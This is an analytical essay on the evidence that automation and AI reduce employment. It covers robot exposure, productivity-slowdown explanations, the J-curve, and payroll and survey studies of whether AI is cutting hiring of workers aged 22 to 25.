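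Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment-to-population ratio by about 0.39 percentage points and its wages by about 0.77 percent, relative to zones with no exposure to robots. That is roughly six jobs lost per robot. The national loss is smaller because robots make goods cheaper for people elsewhere. Using an economic model to account for this, they estimated that the national employment-to-population ratio fell by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42 percent.

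The local result is hard to explain without automation. The national estimate is less certain because comparing places cannot measure effects that all of them share equally, so it relies on a model for those. Even if the national estimate is right, 400,000 jobs is about 6 percent of the seven million that Bernstein blamed on slow growth in output. In Germany, by contrast, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, 2021) found that regions with more robots lost factory jobs but gained about as many in services.

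Acemoglu and Restrepo confirm part of what Brynjolfsson and McAfee claimed, that machines can reduce employment and pay for years in the places that adopt them. But industrial robots were an established technology that spread slowly, and the period studied ends four years before *Race Against the Machine* was published, so the study offers little support for the idea that digital technology had caused the national slump.

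### Why was productivity growing so slowly?

The slowdown in productivity was awkward for Brynjolfsson. Atkinson had argued that if machines were destroying many jobs, productivity should grow faster, but after 2012 it grew at little more than 1 percent a year. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson addressed this puzzle in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017). US labor productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, even as AI systems began to match people at recognizing images and speech.

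Brynjolfsson and his coauthors considered four explanations for weak productivity growth despite advances in AI. The hopes for AI might be false. The benefits might be real but missing from the statistics, as with free online services. A few companies might be capturing the gains and wasting much of them fighting off rivals. Or the technology might work but need many years to spread. They thought each explanation had some merit and that the slow spread mattered most.

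They argued, in part, that slow productivity growth in the past is a poor reason to expect it in the future, because growth in one decade of American history predicts almost nothing about growth in the next. They also estimated how much self-driving vehicles alone might contribute. About 3.5 million Americans drove vehicles for a living in 2016. If self-driving vehicles allowed 1.5 million people to do the same work, the private economy could produce as much with 120 million workers as it had with 122 million, making productivity 1.7 percent higher. Over ten years, that would add 0.17 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Several such applications together could end the slowdown.

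The delay had a precedent in electricity. About half of American factories still had no electric power in 1919, some 30 years after the technology was ready. The big gains came only when owners stopped putting one large motor where the steam engine had been, gave each machine its own motor, and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

In 2012 Brynjolfsson stressed that productivity was at record levels, and by 2017 he was explaining why it was disappointing. Both descriptions are accurate, because productivity can be at a record high and still be growing slowly. Productivity reaches a record in most years, so the record was never strong evidence that machines were advancing unusually fast.

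The two arguments conflict more seriously over speed. In *Race Against the Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that people lose their jobs because companies and workers adapt too slowly to digital technology. In the 2017 paper, companies' slow adaptation is the reason the technology has little effect yet. A company that hasn't learned to use a machine can't replace many workers with it. If new technology takes decades to spread, workers also have more time to retrain, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee had feared they would lack. The two arguments can be reconciled if older digital technology displaced workers in the early 2000s and AI would do so later, but then there was no reason to expect the decoupling to accelerate right after 2012.

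### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson turned the idea of a delay into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A major technology is of little use until companies retrain staff, redesign their operations and develop new products. This work is an investment, but national accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary cost because its results are hard to measure.

Suppose a company has 100 workers and sells $10 million of goods a year. It moves ten of them from production to reorganizing the business around new software, and annual sales drop to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent because the company still employs 100 people, although the ten workers are building something valuable. Two years later they return to production, and with the new system annual sales rise to $11.5 million. Measured productivity jumps by 28 percent, which overstates the improvement,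 partly because the starting figure was artificially low and partly because the reorganization is now a valuable input that nobody counts.

For the whole economy, the error in measured growth is roughly

growth due to uncounted investment − growth due to uncounted capital.

The first term is larger when companies have just started investing, so official statistics understate productivity growth. Later, the accumulated capital contributes more to production, the second term becomes larger, and the statistics overstate growth. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, like a J.

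They estimated the size of the hidden investment from stock prices, since investors often value a company's technology at far more than it cost to buy. After correcting for hidden investment connected with computers and software, they found that total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher than the official level at the end of 2017.

The slowdown remains after this correction. In an earlier version of the paper, the correction was 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, so only 4.6 points were added over the next 13 years. That raises annual growth by roughly 0.35 percentage points, while labor productivity growth slowed by about 1.5 points. Most of the correction applies to the years up to 2004, when growth was already fast.

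The J-curve is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that weak growth means the investment phase isn't over. But Brynjolfsson accepted a deadline when he bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth would average more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The average up to early 2026 was a little over 2 percent, so he is ahead. Productivity fell by 1.5 percent in 2022, then grew by 2.1 percent in 2023, 2.9 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector*.

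In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the gains from AI were becoming visible, citing his own estimate that US productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025. The official figure was lower, but still about twice the average for 2012 to 2019. AI may explain some of the improvement, but productivity grew fastest in 2024, when many companies were only starting to use AI. If AI is now raising productivity, it should also be affecting employment, first in the occupations that use it most.

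## Is AI reducing employment among young workers?

In 2012 Brynjolfsson predicted that productivity would keep growing faster than employment. Ten years later he was more concerned with whether companies use AI to replace workers or to help them do more. He argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that this choice largely decides who gains from the technology. Both uses raise output per hour, but workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power and more of the gains go to the machines' owners, while workers who become more productive with the machines' help can still demand a share.

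Airline pilots are his example of the second case. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much farther in an hour. Demand for flights was elastic, in the terms of his earlier book with McAfee, and grew so much that airlines needed more pilots.

The title refers to a test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thought that researchers who try to make machines imitate people end up building machines that replace people, and that businesses have too strong an incentive to buy them. A manager can swap a machine for a person without redesigning the company, and doesn't have to compensate the worker's family and town for the harm that unemployment does to them. If machines replace enough workers, most people fall into the trap of depending on whoever controls the machines for their income, with no way to improve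 their position.

The essay has no figures on how often companies use AI in each way. Brynjolfsson could look for AI's effects on employment only after chatbots had spread.

### The payroll study

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, released *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study of AI and employment that they have since revised several times. The latest version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers the period up to June 2026. The title refers to workers aged 22 to 25, who may feel the effects of AI before anyone else.

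The data come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. ADP gains and loses clients, which could look like a change in employment, so the researchers followed only the firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month.

They then sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI systems could do or are being used for. Their main measure used ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 of how susceptible each task in a government database of occupations is to automation by language models. Software development and customer service rank high, while construction ranks low. An occupation can score high on this measure even if employers aren't using AI for the work. But five other measures, including one based on people's conversations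 with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, give similar results.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If both had started at 1, they would now stand at 0.89 and 1.10, and

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81.

Employment of young people in the occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

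The 19 percent gap is much larger than the fall in young workers' total employment. When someone takes a job in construction instead of programming, employment falls in the more exposed occupations and rises in the less exposed ones, so the gap widens even though nobody is out of work. About 57 of every 100 young workers were in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. An 11 percent fall leaves 51 of them, while the other 43 grow to 47, so the total drops only from 100 to 98. Young workers still fell behind, because employment in the whole panel grew by about 6 percent.

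Earlier versions of the study put the gap at 13 percent, using data to July 2025, and then at 16 percent, using data to September. Those figures came from a regression that compares more and less exposed workers within the same firm, so that a firm that cuts hiring across all jobs doesn't count as evidence about AI. The new figure doesn't include this adjustment. Without it, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 percentage points since then, not the 6 that the headline figures suggest.

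Brynjolfsson and his coauthors prefer the new measure because it requires no modeling choices, but the old one also now gives their case less support. They reran their original test after improving how they match job titles to occupations and filling in many missing ones. The shortfall in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. In the next most exposed fifth, it remained at about 12 percent.

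### Fewer hires

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment across all ages grew by about 4 percent.

The gap among young workers opened because companies hired fewer of them. The researchers counted a hire when a worker first appeared on a firm's payroll and a separation when a worker left it, whether by quitting or losing the job. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for every age group. For young workers, the drop in separations was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, so layoffs can't explain the gap. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had noticed the same combination of weak hiring and few layoffs after the Great Recession. A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young people most, since they depend most on new openings.

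Base salaries have barely diverged by age or exposure to AI, although Autor expected AI to harm wages more than the number of jobs. It may be too early to tell, because employers are slow to change pay scales. Base salaries also leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where exposure is high.

### Automating and complementary use

The researchers tested the distinction from *The Turing Trap* using the Anthropic Economic Index. For the index, Anthropic, an AI company, sorts conversations with its model Claude by occupational task and by whether Claude does the task for the user or helps the user do it.

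Young workers' employment fell in the occupations where AI was used most to automate work. For each additional standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of automating use, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30, and less than 1 point lower among those over 50. Using AI to complement workers had no clear link with young workers' employment and a small positive link with employment among workers over 40.

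This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why higher interest rates, for example, would hurt young people specifically in occupations where AI is used to automate work. But Claude itself classified the conversations, and people who use Claude may not be typical of their occupations. The results also give little reason to expect that using AI to complement workers will create openings for young people.

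Brynjolfsson and his coauthors suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which they gain from practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. The researchers had an AI model score 7,514 job titles for both kinds of knowledge and found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. However, those are mostly graduate occupations, and the pattern is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education.

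### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they could not yet answer this question definitively. Education makes it especially hard to answer. The table shows how far employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, before and after adjusting for other differences between occupations. The data come from firms in ADP's records since 2018.

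| Adjustment | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

The last figure is not statistically significant. Its margin of error ranges from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3.

The researchers reply that education may be part of how AI affects employment. If AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes some of the effect they are measuring. They therefore treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the two ends of a range. This is reasonable, but the upper end is right only if nothing else hurt young graduates after 2022, and the pandemic disrupted many of these graduates' schooling. The evidence from occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers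 have degrees is more persuasive. There too, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed.

Some of the divergence also predates ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment held up much better in exposed occupations, which gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors point out that the exposed occupations had lost that gain by November 2022 and then lost about 17 more points, which is good evidence that the job market is not just returning to normal. But the relative decline was about 0.45 points a month before ChatGPT and about 0.4 points a month afterwards, so it did not speed up when the technology arrived. The earlier losses may have had a separate cause, such as restaurants and shops rehiring after the lockdowns.

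National surveys show a much smaller gap. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young workers' employment grew only 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. Both sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations. A 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains part of the difference. Another possible reason is that young people who can't get exposed jobs at ADP's clients, which are larger than average, are finding them at other employers.

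### Evidence from other researchers

Government records support the main pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used administrative data linking workers to employers and ranked industries within each state by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment at ages 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer people. Tucker estimated that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

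Tucker also found that hiring dropped immediately, which is puzzling if AI was responsible. Few companies could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within months, and in Brynjolfsson's J-curve model such reorganization takes years. Some companies may have paused hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, but that would be an effect of expectations rather than of automation.

Surveys of unemployment are more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, so they compared 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no unusual rise, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people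 without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

Their findings count against the idea that AI is leaving many more graduates without work. But they are compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a shop counts as employed. A gap that widens a little every year is also hard to detect by comparing one summer with the four before it.

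Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, calculated that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This is evidence against widespread job losses, but it is weak evidence about beginners, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job and the figures therefore leave out anyone who has never had one.

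In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. They reported effects close to zero in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), though their data ended in 2024.

Others accept that young people are finding it harder to get hired but point to remote work instead of AI. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and that he suspected remote work. Managers find it harder to train newcomers they rarely meet. OPB also described a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young people's unemployment.

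According to The Daily Upside, Fed researchers found a gap between younger and older workers even when both had the same AI exposure. This shows that young workers' problems don't come simply from working in more exposed occupations. The comparison doesn't rule out that AI replaces beginners more easily than their experienced colleagues, as Brynjolfsson and his coauthors suspect.

Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) used data from online professional profiles and job advertisements to make the case that remote work contributed to the fall in junior hiring. Once they accounted for remote work, AI exposure explained much less of the fall. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors applied the same method to the ADP records and got the opposite result, with AI exposure remaining important and remote work explaining less. In their results, one standard deviation more AI exposure goes with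 a fall of 1.5 percentage points in young workers' share of new hires between 2019 and 2025. But it also goes with a share 0.6 points lower in 2018 than in 2019, long before ChatGPT, so the method is capturing something besides the effect of chatbots.

Remote work can't fully explain why young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, because the same pattern held among jobs that people can't do from home. These include bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, who are fairly exposed to AI and mostly have to come to work.

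Interest rates are another possible explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. According to Brookings's summary of *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Curto Millet found the present evidence reassuring but recommended continued monitoring. However, adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the ADP results. That adjustment is based on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, and those responses were mostly in industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect on office jobs.

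The technology industry's hiring slump after the pandemic is not enough to explain the pattern either. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the effect remains "if you take out the entire tech industry".

### Brynjolfsson's forecast for 2030

Brynjolfsson doesn't expect the damage to show in the national unemployment rate. In an August 2026 Washington Post interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he predicted that by 2030 AI would be enormously more capable, productivity would be growing faster and unemployment would look "unremarkable", within its historical range, which includes the high unemployment of 2012.

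He was more worried about people starting their careers. He called the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening", and warned that if companies don't hire beginners now, they won't have experienced staff later. Even so, overall unemployment could stay at normal levels, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP panel and many can find other work.

As in *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson thought the outcome depended on how companies use AI. He said that American tax policy favors capital over labor and so encourages companies to replace workers with machines. He also mentioned a company that was instead using AI to train its young employees faster.
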